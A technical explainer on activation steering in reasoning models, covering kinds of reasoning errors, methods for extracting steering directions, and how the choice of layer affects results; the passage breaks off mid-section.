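# Steering reasoning models to make fewer wrong turns: where to intervene, what else changes, and what it costs

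## What is a wrong turn in a reasoning trace, and what does steering do to it?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. The trace often runs to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and along the way the model can take a step that doesn't follow, replace a correct answer with a wrong one, or repeat itself. Activation steering is one attempt to make these wrong turns rarer. It changes the vectors that the model computes while it writes, usually at one chosen layer, and leaves the model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged.

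### How a transformer writes a trace

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing itself.

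Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block (a small neural network, short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token position separately. If h is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, the layer computes

m = h + attention(h)

h⁺ = m + MLP(m)

and passes h⁺ to the next layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, write the layer in this way and leave out the rescaling steps that real models also contain. Because layers only add, whatever one of them writes stays in the stream until a later one cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Steering relies on this. A vector that a researcher adds from outside travels on through the remaining layers like anything the model wrote there itself.

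After the last layer comes the unembedding: a matrix W multiplies the vector at the last position and yields one score, z, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)), with the sum over all tokens s.

Suppose only three tokens were possible, "So", "Wait" and "Then", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the score of "Wait" by one point changes them to 47%, 47% and 6%. "Then" loses nearly a third of its probability even though its score stays the same.

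The program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures make it pick other tokens more often. The program never deletes tokens, so a bad step stays in the text and the model makes every later prediction from text that includes it.

### Three kinds of wrong turn

Take a small problem: a shirt costs 80 euros after a discount of 20%, so what did it cost before? The answer is 100 euros. A trace may contain a false step:

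> The discount was 20% of 80 euros, which is 16 euros.
>
> So the shirt cost 96 euros before.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) counts a step as false if the problem statement and the earlier verified steps do not justify its claims. The first line fails this test because the shop took 20% off the old price, not off 80 euros. The second line's arithmetic is correct but relies on a false premise, even though 96 is the number that looks wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) treats this as a general difficulty, since a checker may first object well after the step that introduced the error. It also notes that a trace with invalid steps can still end in the right answer, so final answers alone are a poor measure of how many steps are false.

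Wrong turns are still associated with wrong answers. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), accuracy was 40% lower when the first step was incorrect. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whole traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and rebuilt them as trees of intermediate results. It used three kinds of puzzle where a program can check whether each result follows from earlier ones. On every task, the model's own verification caught fewer than a third of the invalid derivations. Traces with an invalid derivation had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with traces of the same length on the same task that had none.

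A trace can also reach the right answer and then leave it:

> 80 euros is four fifths of the old price, so the shirt cost 100 euros.
>
> Wait, 20% of 80 is 16, so it cost 96 euros.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, call this answer drift. Let a be the correct answer, and let a₁, a₂, …, aₖ be the answers the trace commits to, in order. The trace shows answer drift if its last answer is wrong but an earlier one was right, that is, if aₖ ≠ a and aᵢ = a for some i < k. The example qualifies, since its list is (100, 96). The list (96, 100) is a successful correction, and (100, 96, 100) does not count either, because its last answer is correct.

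The definition is easy to apply because it needs only an answer key and a search for phrases such as "the answer is". However, the two traces that Lee and colleagues print as illustrations reach the right answer, check it repeatedly, and run out of tokens without giving a final answer. The excerpts contain no wrong answer, so they do not strictly meet the definition of drift.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines about 9,400 finished traces from three open models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. In 84 to 89% of them, the model proposed only one distinct answer, though it proposed that answer five to nine times on average. Answer drift could therefore occur in at most 16% of any model's traces, and the true share must be lower because some changes of answer are corrections.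 The share was higher among failing traces on the puzzles of Li and colleagues, where between a sixth and a third had held a correct solution at some point.

The third kind is the loop:

> 80 euros is the price after the discount, so I need the price before it.
>
> I need the price before the discount, since 80 euros is the price after it.

A reasoning trace can repeat itself until it reaches the token limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive units of text) occurs in it at least 20 times. They tested open models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. At low temperature, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose traces it was trained on, looped in 4%. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes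 numerical loops from statement loops, which repeat whole sentences. Only statement loops are markedly more common in reasoning models than in other language models.

A trace can repeat itself without being stuck in a loop. In the puzzle traces of Li and colleagues, deriving a result a second time barely changed the odds of a wrong ending. The three kinds of wrong turn can also overlap. In one trace that Pipis and colleagues describe, the model misapplied the condition for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, and started over, making the same mistake several times. This loop consisted of a repeated false step, so a method that only broke the loop would not correct the mistake.

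### Why backtracking is a different thing

Now consider a fourth trace:

> 20% of 80 is 16, so the shirt cost 96 euros.
>
> But 20% off 96 euros gives 76.80 euros, not 80. Let me start from the old price instead.

This is backtracking, which Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, define as text in which the model abandons its current approach and explores another. Here it leads the model to the right answer, whereas in the second trace above it led the model away from one. The definition covers both cases because it doesn't depend on whether the change of approach helps.

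Many methods look for premature switches by searching for words such as "alternatively". Li and colleagues found that in half of the steps flagged by these words, the model was leaving a line of reasoning that could no longer reach a solution, so switching was correct. Penalizing every use of these words would have penalized good switches as often as bad ones.

Much backtracking leaves the answer unchanged. In the models Cheng and colleagues studied, words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" follow at least half of the answers proposed mid-trace. Most of those traces contain only one distinct answer, so the model usually reaches the same answer again some hundreds of tokens later. Lee and colleagues did find explicit changes of approach more than four times as common in incorrect traces as in correct ones. But hard problems produce both changes of approach and wrong answers, so the correlation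 doesn't show which causes which. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that is also divided, with some studies crediting reflection with preventing collapse and others finding it superficial.

### Three ways to change an activation

Steering assumes that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the vectors inside the model. Researchers usually find this direction by subtracting the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it. Let v be a vector of length 1 in that direction. Suppose that a larger component along v makes backtracking more likely, and a researcher wants less backtracking. In a two-dimensional example, let v = (1, 0) and let the activation be h = (3, 4). Then h has length 5, its component along v is h·v = 3, and the angle between h and v is about 53°.

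Addition is the simplest operation. It adds a multiple α of v, here a negative one:

h + αv = (3, 4) − 2 × (1, 0) = (1, 4)

The angle to v grows to 76° and the length shrinks to 4.1. Every activation shifts by the same vector, whatever its starting value. An activation with no component along v, such as (0, 4), would end up at (−2, 4), which has a negative component along v.

Removal, or directional ablation, which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) sets beside addition as the other popular method, takes out exactly what is there:

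h − (h·v)v = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

It has no strength to tune, and it leaves an activation without a component along v untouched.

Rotation turns the activation and keeps its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write it with a target γ, the cosine of the angle that h should make with v afterwards. Let r be the length of h, and u the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to v, here (0, 1). For γ = 0.28,

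r(γv + √(1 − γ²) u) = 5 × (0.28, 0.96) = (1.4, 4.8)

which has length 5 and lies at 74° to v. The three operations are close relatives. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that, with length held fixed, addition approximates a rotation through a small angle and removal amounts to a rotation to 90°. In the example that rotation gives (0, 5), where plain removal gives (0, 4).

The difference in length apparently matters very little for what the activation expresses, but it matters more for fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They could read these properties from an activation's direction almost as well as from the whole vector, but could read almost nothing from its length alone. Under strong rotation, increasing the length modestly often kept the models' text more stable than keeping the length fixed. None of the four datasets concerned reasoning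 behaviours, so these results are only a guide here.

The relative strength of a given α also depends on the activation's length. A push of 2 is 40% of an activation of length 5, but only 2% of one of length 100. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the residual stream's length grows exponentially with depth in several models. A steering strength is therefore hard to interpret without the usual activation length at that layer.

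### Reading and comparing

Three tools recur in the experiments. A linear probe is a simple classifier on activations. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the current answer is right, it computes

P(yes) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where a researcher fits w and b on labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues warn that an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information. Nor does it show that anyone can act on it: *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) carries in its subtitle the finding that such methods failed to correct a model's errors "despite near-perfect internal representations".

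The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix W to an activation h from a middle layer. The result, softmax(Wh), shows which tokens the model would give the highest probability if it stopped at that layer. This is approximate because middle layers may not use the same coordinates as the last one.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution Q lies from another, P:

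KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For the change from 67%, 24% and 9% to 47%, 47% and 6% in the earlier example, it is about 0.11 with natural logarithms.

### What a push can and cannot do

Steering directly changes the probabilities of the next tokens. Cheng and colleagues, for example, extracted a direction that tracks a model's professed confidence and added it only at the token where a proposed answer ends. This lowered the probability that a backtracking word came next by 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model.

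In the shirt example, such a push keeps the trace that had reached 100 euros at 100, which removes one wrong turn. But it also keeps the trace that had reached 96 euros at 96, because it removes the check that would have corrected the answer. A steering method must therefore first make the model take fewer wrong turns, not just write fewer of the words that tend to accompany them.

The second requirement is that steering should change little else. Every later layer takes the altered stream as input, so if v overlaps with directions that serve other purposes, activations along those directions shift too. This non-target drift can appear in the activations, in the next-token probabilities (where KL divergence can measure it), or in performance on unrelated tasks. Steering with zero strength meets the second requirement perfectly but fails the first entirely, so a steering result means little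 without measurements of both.

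## How is a steering direction for a reasoning behaviour found?

To steer a model to backtrack less, a researcher first needs a vector that represents backtracking in that model. The usual method is difference of means, which subtracts one average of the model's activations from another. Newer methods learn directions from unlabelled traces, or reconstruct activations from edited descriptions of those activations. Any of these methods can also capture features that merely occur alongside the behaviour, in which case steering with the vector changes those features too.

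### Averaging and subtracting

Venhoff and colleagues developed a method that later papers follow. They used three small reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's traces.

The first step is to collect reasoning traces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, such as mathematical logic, spatial reasoning and lateral thinking, and the models answered them at temperature zero. Each response was limited to 1,000 tokens, so the data cover short traces and the openings of long ones.

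GPT-4o then split the traces into passages and gave each passage one of six labels: initializing (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, estimating uncertainty, and backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues tested steering on only the last four, because any language model restates tasks and makes deductions. They note that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or labelled one that wasn't there.

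Next comes the averaging. For each labelled passage they took the activations at up to ten tokens, including the token just before the passage begins, where the model turns to the new behaviour. At a given layer, the vector for backtracking is

u = (mean of h over backtracking passages) − (mean of h over all traces)

The second mean covers all traces because nobody has a matching set of traces that are identical except for the backtracking. Suppose the first mean is (5, 2) and the second is (3, 2). Then u = (2, 0). The second coordinate, which might represent that the text is about mathematics, cancels because its average is the same in both means. But the subtraction doesn't remove features that usually accompany backtracking. If a model backtracks mostly late in its traces, u also points partly towards "late in the trace".

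Venhoff and colleagues rescaled each u to the length of the mean activation at its layer, which makes vectors for different behaviours comparable. They now had one candidate per layer and had to choose. The direct test would add each candidate just before a labelled passage and measure how far the next-token probabilities move, but this takes a separate run of the model for every candidate and passage. They used a cheaper estimate called attribution patching:

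change in L ≈ u · ∇L

Here L measures the change in the model's output, and the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which L changes as each number in h changes. This linear approximation is less reliable for large changes to h, such as adding a vector as long as the mean activation.

The estimates peaked in the middle layers. For backtracking, the best layer was 12 of 32 in the Llama model, 17 of 28 in the smaller Qwen model and 29 of 48 in the larger one. Venhoff and colleagues left out early layers where the vectors closely resembled the input vectors of particular tokens. A high estimate means that a vector changes the next token a lot, but only steering can test whether the change is towards backtracking.

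The last step was to steer the models on 50 new tasks. In all three models, adding a vector raised the share of tokens devoted to the behaviour, and subtracting it lowered that share. The test measured the behaviours but not whether the answers improved. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking point partly in the same direction, so subtracting one removes some of the other.

The contrasting examples can be synthetic. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) examines a steering direction for looping that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built for a small Qwen model from short synthetic texts with and without repetition. This direction worked substantially better than one built from the Qwen model's own traces. A plausible reason is that short synthetic pairs differ in little besides the repetition.

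### A vector from before the backtracking begins

The activations around the word "Wait" partly reflect the word itself, so a vector from those tokens might describe the result of the decision to backtrack rather than what led to it. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested vectors from earlier tokens. They used traces for 300 prompts from the 8-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Vectors from layer 10 worked best when they came from tokens about 13 to 8 positions before the backtracking began, a window that usually covers the start of the preceding sentence. These vectors worked better than those from the backtracking tokens themselves.

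Their other change was to compute the vector from a different model's activations. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that DeepSeek had started from, over the same traces, which it had not written. The resulting vector had a cosine of 0.74 with the one from the reasoning model, an angle of about 42°. This is a close match, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02.

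Both vectors made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, by about the same amount. Neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that both models represent some feature of the text that tends to precede backtracking, but that only the reasoning model has learned to backtrack in response to it. They say reasoning training "repurposed" an existing representation. They don't know what the feature is. In a shorter post on the Alignment Forum, Ward, Lin and colleagues say they tested whether it represents uncertainty, and that the results were inconclusive.

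A simpler explanation would be that the vector directly raises the score of "wait", with no help from the layers in between. To check, Ward and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector and looked at the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". The base model's vector from layer 10, which steered best, did not noticeably raise these scores. Vectors from later layers did, but they steered less well. The layer-10 vector's effect must therefore come from what the later layers compute from it.

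This is good evidence that the direction can cause backtracking in this model, but weaker evidence that it normally does. Ward and colleagues found the direction throughout unsteered traces, including in places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. A small push along the direction had no effect, while a moderate one produced backtracking. They suspect that several such signals jointly trigger backtracking and that they found one of them. Random noise also produced some extra "Wait" tokens, though far fewer than the direction did.

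Their measure has a weakness too, because it counts words. GPT-4o judged 63% of the sentences containing "wait" to be backtracking without steering, and 48% under the strongest steering in that comparison. GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge. When Ward and colleagues read such sentences themselves, they accepted about 83%. Still, the drop suggests that some of the extra "wait"s under strong steering don't introduce a change of approach.

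If base models already contain what reasoning requires, steering might make them reason. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. As the base model wrote, they compared each next token with the one the reasoning model would choose. Where the two differed, a classifier on the reasoning model's activations picked one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, and they added the matching vector to the base model. They had trained these vectors by gradient descent to make the base model predict the reasoning model's tokens.

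Steering the base models closed about 76% of the accuracy gap, on average, between them and reasoning models trained purely by reinforcement learning (practice on problems, with a reward for right answers). For example, one base model with 7 billion weights rose from 71.5% to 90.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where its reasoning counterpart reached 93.4%. Steering was applied to only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. Random directions of the same length made the base models worse, so the improvement depended on the learned directions.

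With distilled models, steering closed only 11% of the gap. For the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied, it closed essentially none. The base model scored 45.6% on GSM8K without steering and 44.0% with it, while the distilled model scored 94.3%. The follow-up study concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones, though it acknowledges that better vectors might narrow the difference. Ward's result fits this reading if "repurposing" refers only to the signal that precedes backtracking. The Llama base model has that signal, but distillation probably had to add the mechanism that turns it into a change of approach.

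### Finding directions without labels

The averaging recipe can only find behaviours that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is a small network that learns a fixed set of directions w₁, w₂, … and writes each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, and most of the coefficients z are zero. Training minimizes the squared error of this sum plus a penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients.

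*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RISE, which trains an autoencoder without labels. The researchers collected the 1.5-billion-weight distilled Qwen model's traces for 500 mathematics questions, split each trace into steps at its line breaks, and trained the autoencoder on the activation at each break. It learned 2,048 directions. GPT-5 then sorted the steps into reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking and everything else, and the researchers checked which directions were most active in each group. They discarded directions that were strongly active for more than one behaviour and averaged the remaining reflection directions into a single vector.

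At the end of each step, they then removed or amplified the component of the model's final-layer activation along this vector. On problems from the 2025 AIME contest, the unsteered model wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps. Suppression at two strengths reduced this to 73.6 and 58.6, and amplification at two strengths raised it to 131.0 and 166.9. The same direction also worked on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where suppression reduced reflection steps from 53.2 to 45.4 and amplification raised them to 62.8.

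The autoencoder's directions can also be combined to steer behaviours that are hard to label. For confidence, the RISE researchers used optimization to find the mix of directions that made the next-token probabilities most concentrated. Steering with this mix cut reflection on the AIME problems from 90.5 to 33.8 steps and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question in 30. The researchers also combined three confidence vectors using weights learned separately for each question, so the steering vector was no longer fixed. This raised accuracy by up to 4.7 points and cut token use by 13.7%.

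The RISE paper proves that a sparse autoencoder finds the directions that make up a model's activations if each activation is a sum of a few, nearly perpendicular ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) works through a case where that assumption fails. In this case, an activation consists of one stable component of size a, which accompanies reasoning, and varied content of total size b spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. Each of those directions then carries only about b/√(k − 1). With a = b = 1 and k = 101, the stable component has size 1 and every other component about 0.1. An encoder that keeps only large components keeps the stable one and drops the rest, although the rest makes up half of the activation's squared length. If the stable component is a habitual phrase, the autoencoder captures that phrase and not the reasoning it accompanies.

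The steering results partly answer this worry, since the reflection vector changes how often the model reflects, but they don't show that it changes the reasoning behind those reflections. In the follow-up study, Venhoff and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, with at most 50 directions each, to discover kinds of reasoning step. They chose not to steer with these directions because an autoencoder finds directions that explain variation in the activations, which may not be the ones that cause behaviour. They did find that the small autoencoders were stable. When they retrained one with 15 directions from five random starting points, on average 93% of the directions matched between runs, compared with roughly 30% for large autoencoders in earlier work.

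### Editing a description of the activation

In a third method, the researcher writes the desired change in words. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of trained models. The verbalizer turns an activation into an English description, and the reconstructor turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko trained the pair on layer 20 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B.

The raw material was a single trace on a contest problem, with 35 places where the next paragraph opened with a word of doubt such as "Wait" or "But". At each place the verbalizer wrote a description whose last paragraph predicted the coming text. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a fixed one that predicts an ordinary continuation beginning with "Therefore", and kept the rest. If R is the reconstructor, e the original description and e′ the edited one, each place yields a difference

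δ = R(e′) − R(e)

Vitenko scaled each of the 35 differences to length 1 and averaged them into one direction, N. During generation, the program adds N at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, scaled to the same length as the activation. Steering no longer requires the verbalizer or the reconstructor.

A small experiment tested whether single edits have the effect their text describes. Without an edit, the model went on to express doubt 96.5% of the time at the point just before a "Wait" paragraph. One weak edit towards continuing lowered this to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1%. At ordinary paragraph breaks, an edit whose text described doubt raised the rate from 8.8% to 35.1%.

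Over whole answers, N shortened the output on the full GSM8K test by 45.8% and cost 0.8 points of accuracy. Vitenko also built a direction by difference of means, from 297 traces. Each trace supplied one paragraph break before "Wait" and one before an ordinary paragraph at a similar depth, so this version avoids the problem of lateness in the trace. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, the two directions and a plain request to be concise compared as follows:

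| Method on MATH-500 | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Edited descriptions (N) | 31.3% | −3.1 points |
| Difference of means | 20.1% | −1.5 points |
| Prompt asking for concise solutions | 23.9% | −1.8 points |

N saves the most and loses the most, so this table doesn't show that it is the better direction. Vitenko also tuned the two directions separately, so the averaged one was applied at half the strength and started later. In a smaller test at equal strength, both removed about 90% of the doubt paragraphs, but N shortened the median reasoning by 55% and the averaged direction by 27%. The directions evidently differ in more than how well they suppress words of doubt.

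On competition problems, Vitenko found that steering lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points in every Qwen3 model tested, including one with 235 billion weights. Part of the reason may be that N represents checking in general, not just needless checking. At one of the 35 places, the edit removed a justified doubt, because the model had just computed an area of 624 where the problem gave 288. Vitenko tried building a direction only from redundant checks, those that started from a right answer and left it right. It was almost identical to a direction built from checks that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, with a cosine of 0.98 to 0.99. Skipping the steering wherever a probe predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than skipping it at random.

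The wording of the edit mattered more than the choice of trace. Directions from different traces had cosines of 0.93 or more with each other, while five paraphrases of the replacement text gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.75. When the edit predicted doubt, the resulting direction, averaged over the same 35 places, did not reliably add doubt, although reversing N did. Vitenko suggests that the activations before doubt already contained most of what this edit would add. The autoencoder recovers only about 30% of the variation in activations from reasoning traces, compared with 63% on web and chat text. Vitenko did not try hand-written descriptions in place of the verbalizer's, so it is unclear how much the verbalizer contributes.

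### Hewitt's objection to linearity

These methods get the vector from different sources, but people usually take its direction to represent a behaviour and the steering strength to set how much of that behaviour the model shows. This is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues against building on this hypothesis. He disputes its claims that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two concepts' vectors gives both concepts together.

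Hewitt trained a single direction v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. At each strength, v steers a language model towards a different one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not towards the other three. Moving from α₁ to α₂ therefore changes which behaviour the model shows, rather than only giving more or less of the first one.

In the second experiment, the vector v₁ steers the model towards one task and v₂ steers it towards another. Their sum, v₁ + v₂, steers it towards a third task unrelated to either, so adding these vectors does not combine their behaviours.

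Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent and sees no good reason to call averaged or autoencoder vectors more natural. Gradient descent can exploit any quirk of the network, whereas a difference of means comes from activations that the model really produced. But the mean of many activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and trained vectors generally steer better with less damage to the text. Hewitt grants that somebody might define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples, and asks those who rely on the distinction to provide such a definition.

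The reply still has some force. Hewitt found vectors that break the rule by searching for them, which doesn't show how often a vector from averaged activations would break it. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The reflection vector from RISE appears to follow the rule across the five strengths its makers tried, since the number of reflection steps rose steadily.

The objection doesn't change any measured effect, including Ward and colleagues' finding that a base model's vector makes a reasoning model backtrack. It weakens inferences from measured effects to unmeasured ones. In VERS, for example, reversing N at a quarter of the usual strength nearly doubled the number of doubt paragraphs and barely changed accuracy, but at full strength, 55% of the outputs ran until they hit the token limit. Likewise, someone who has one vector against loops and another against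 needless backtracking has to test their sum, because it may not reduce both.

Hewitt's result also bears on the attempt to make base models reason. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the base model must be doing the reasoning, because a handful of vectors applied to a small share of tokens carries too little information to dictate the right answers. But a small network sets the strength of each vector, and it learned to do so from the reasoning model's tokens. If one direction can produce four behaviours at four strengths, the vectors can convey more than their number suggests. The controls with random directions don't settle this, because Hewitt's effect depends on directions trained to produce it. Repeating the experiment with a single fixed strength for each vector would be a more direct test.

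## What changes when the intervention is at the last layer instead of a middle one?

A steering vector added at a middle layer passes through all the later layers, and each of them can respond to it differently depending on the context. A vector added after the last layer goes straight to the unembedding, where it can only raise or lower each token's score by the same amount throughout the trace.

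### A fixed bias on token scores

Let h be the vector that leaves the last layer at some position, and let w(t) be the row of the unembedding matrix for token t. The score of t is z(t) = w(t)·h. If a researcher adds v, the score becomes

z′(t) = w(t)·(h + v) = z(t) + w(t)·v

The extra term, w(t)·v, depends on the token and on v but not on h, so it is the same in every context. Adding v therefore adds a fixed bias to each token's score, which a program could also do without changing the activations.

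This leaves out the final normalisation, which rescales the activation just before the unembedding, usually by dividing it by the typical size of its entries. The biases are then somewhat smaller where the activation is large, but they keep the same proportions to one another.

A fixed change in score is not a fixed change in probability. Suppose that v lowers the score of "Wait" by 1.5 and leaves the other scores alone. Here are two contexts, each with three possible tokens, and with the KL divergence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

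| Scores before (So, Wait, other) | Probability of "Wait" before | After | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

In both contexts, the odds of "Wait" against any other token fall by a factor of about 4.5 (e^1.5). But "Wait" loses more probability in the second context, where the model assigns it a high probability, perhaps rightly. At temperature zero, the push wouldn't change either choice, because "So" was already the most likely token in the first context and "Wait" remains the most likely in the second.

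The divergence has a simple formula. If the bias lowers the score of one token by c, and that token had probability p, then

KL = cp + log(1 − p + p·exp(−c))

For c = 1.5, this is below 0.01 when "Wait" has a probability of 1%, and it peaks at about 0.27 when the probability is near 60%. A bias against "Wait" therefore has little effect at the many positions where the model was unlikely to write it.

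Adding v at the last layer would rarely change only one token's score. The unembedding matrix has a row of a few thousand numbers for each of more than 100,000 tokens, so many rows overlap in direction. A vector that lowers the score of "Wait" also lowers the scores of tokens whose rows point in a similar direction.

A push at the last layer can affect the rest of the reasoning trace only through the token that the program appends. Attention in each layer uses the activations that entered that same layer at earlier tokens, and no layer takes the last layer's output as input. A push at a middle layer can also affect later tokens through the altered activations, because the layers above it use them again for every later token.

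Removal works slightly differently from addition. Taking out the component along v, where v has length 1, gives

z′(t) = z(t) − (h·v)(w(t)·v)

The factor h·v varies with the context, so removal has a stronger effect in some places than in others, but the proportions between the tokens' biases never change.

### One trained vector per layer

We can estimate how much this restriction limits performance from *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, in which Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) compared every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers). They froze each model's weights, inserted a single vector after one layer, and trained that vector by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and training adjusted the vector to make the better-scoring solutions more likely. They repeated this process separately for each layer.

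Each vector is the most useful fixed addition to the activations that training could find at its layer. It isn't computed by averaging activations, and it doesn't represent a named behaviour such as backtracking. This makes the comparison between layers fairer than it would be with extracted vectors, where a poor result might reflect a poor vector rather than the layer.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at temperature 1, and the share of the gap between the untrained and fully trained models that each intervention closed.

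| Intervention | Qwen accuracy | Gap closed | Llama accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 51% | 14.7% | 20% |
| Vector at the penultimate layer | 36.9% | 77% | 20.1% | 57% |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1% | 87% | 24.7% | 88% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 97% | 25.8% | 96% |
| Training all weights | 43.8% | 100% | 26.4% | 100% |

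The best single layer was 16 in Qwen and 9 in Llama, counting from 0. Most other layers came fairly close. Even a vector after the first layer reached 35.1% in Qwen and 21.0% in Llama, well above the last layer's results in both models.

Part of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. At temperature 1 the untrained models often pick unlikely tokens, and switching to temperature 0 raises accuracy to 24.8% for Qwen and 21.5% for Llama. Llama with its last-layer vector scores below 21.5% when sampled at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the same vector adds almost nothing (21.6%), while the best middle-layer vector reaches 26.6%. Qwen's last-layer vector still helps at temperature 0, raising accuracy to 38.7%, compared with 43.9% for the best layer.

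The decline towards the output is uneven. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen reached only about 21%, less than at the last layer. Sinii and colleagues traced this to the rescaling step at the start of layer 25, since a vector inserted just after that step did about as well as one at layer 25. Testing only one late layer could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about late layers in general.

### How a push changes on its way up

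To test whether a middle-layer vector simply turns into the last-layer vector by the time it reaches the last layer, Sinii and colleagues ran each model with and without a vector and measured the difference in activations at every later layer. One layer up, this shift was nearly the same for all tokens, but it then became more dependent on context. For the vector at layer 14 of Qwen, the average cosine between a single token's shift and the mean shift fell to 0.50 at layer 25, then rose to 0.71 at the last layer.

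The shift also moved away from the vectors trained for the later layers. The shift that started at layer 14 had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the trained vector at layer 15, but only 0.09 with the one at layer 26. Orthogonal vectors can sometimes produce the same behaviour, so the researchers also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the originals. These did worse. The vectors at different depths apparently rely on different mechanisms.

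Vectors added at any layer below the last produced similar average shifts at the top of Qwen, with cosines of at least 0.75 between them. The shift from the last-layer vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. The remaining layers therefore turn a vector added at any earlier layer into roughly the same average effect on the token scores, while training at the last layer found a different effect.

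Training at the last layer could have found the same average shift, because any constant shift is available there. The last-layer vector still fell well short of the others, which suggests that much of a middle-layer vector's benefit comes from the part of its shift that varies with context. A typical token's shift from layer 14 has a cosine of 0.71 with the average, or an angle of about 45°, so the varying part is large.

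### "To", "Step" and the layer before last

The last-layer vector in Qwen closed half the gap mainly by changing how solutions begin. When Sinii and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, the best-aligned token was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. The next closest were other spellings of "To", along with "So" and "For". Across 1,000 problems, the vector raised probability most for "To" as the first token of the response.

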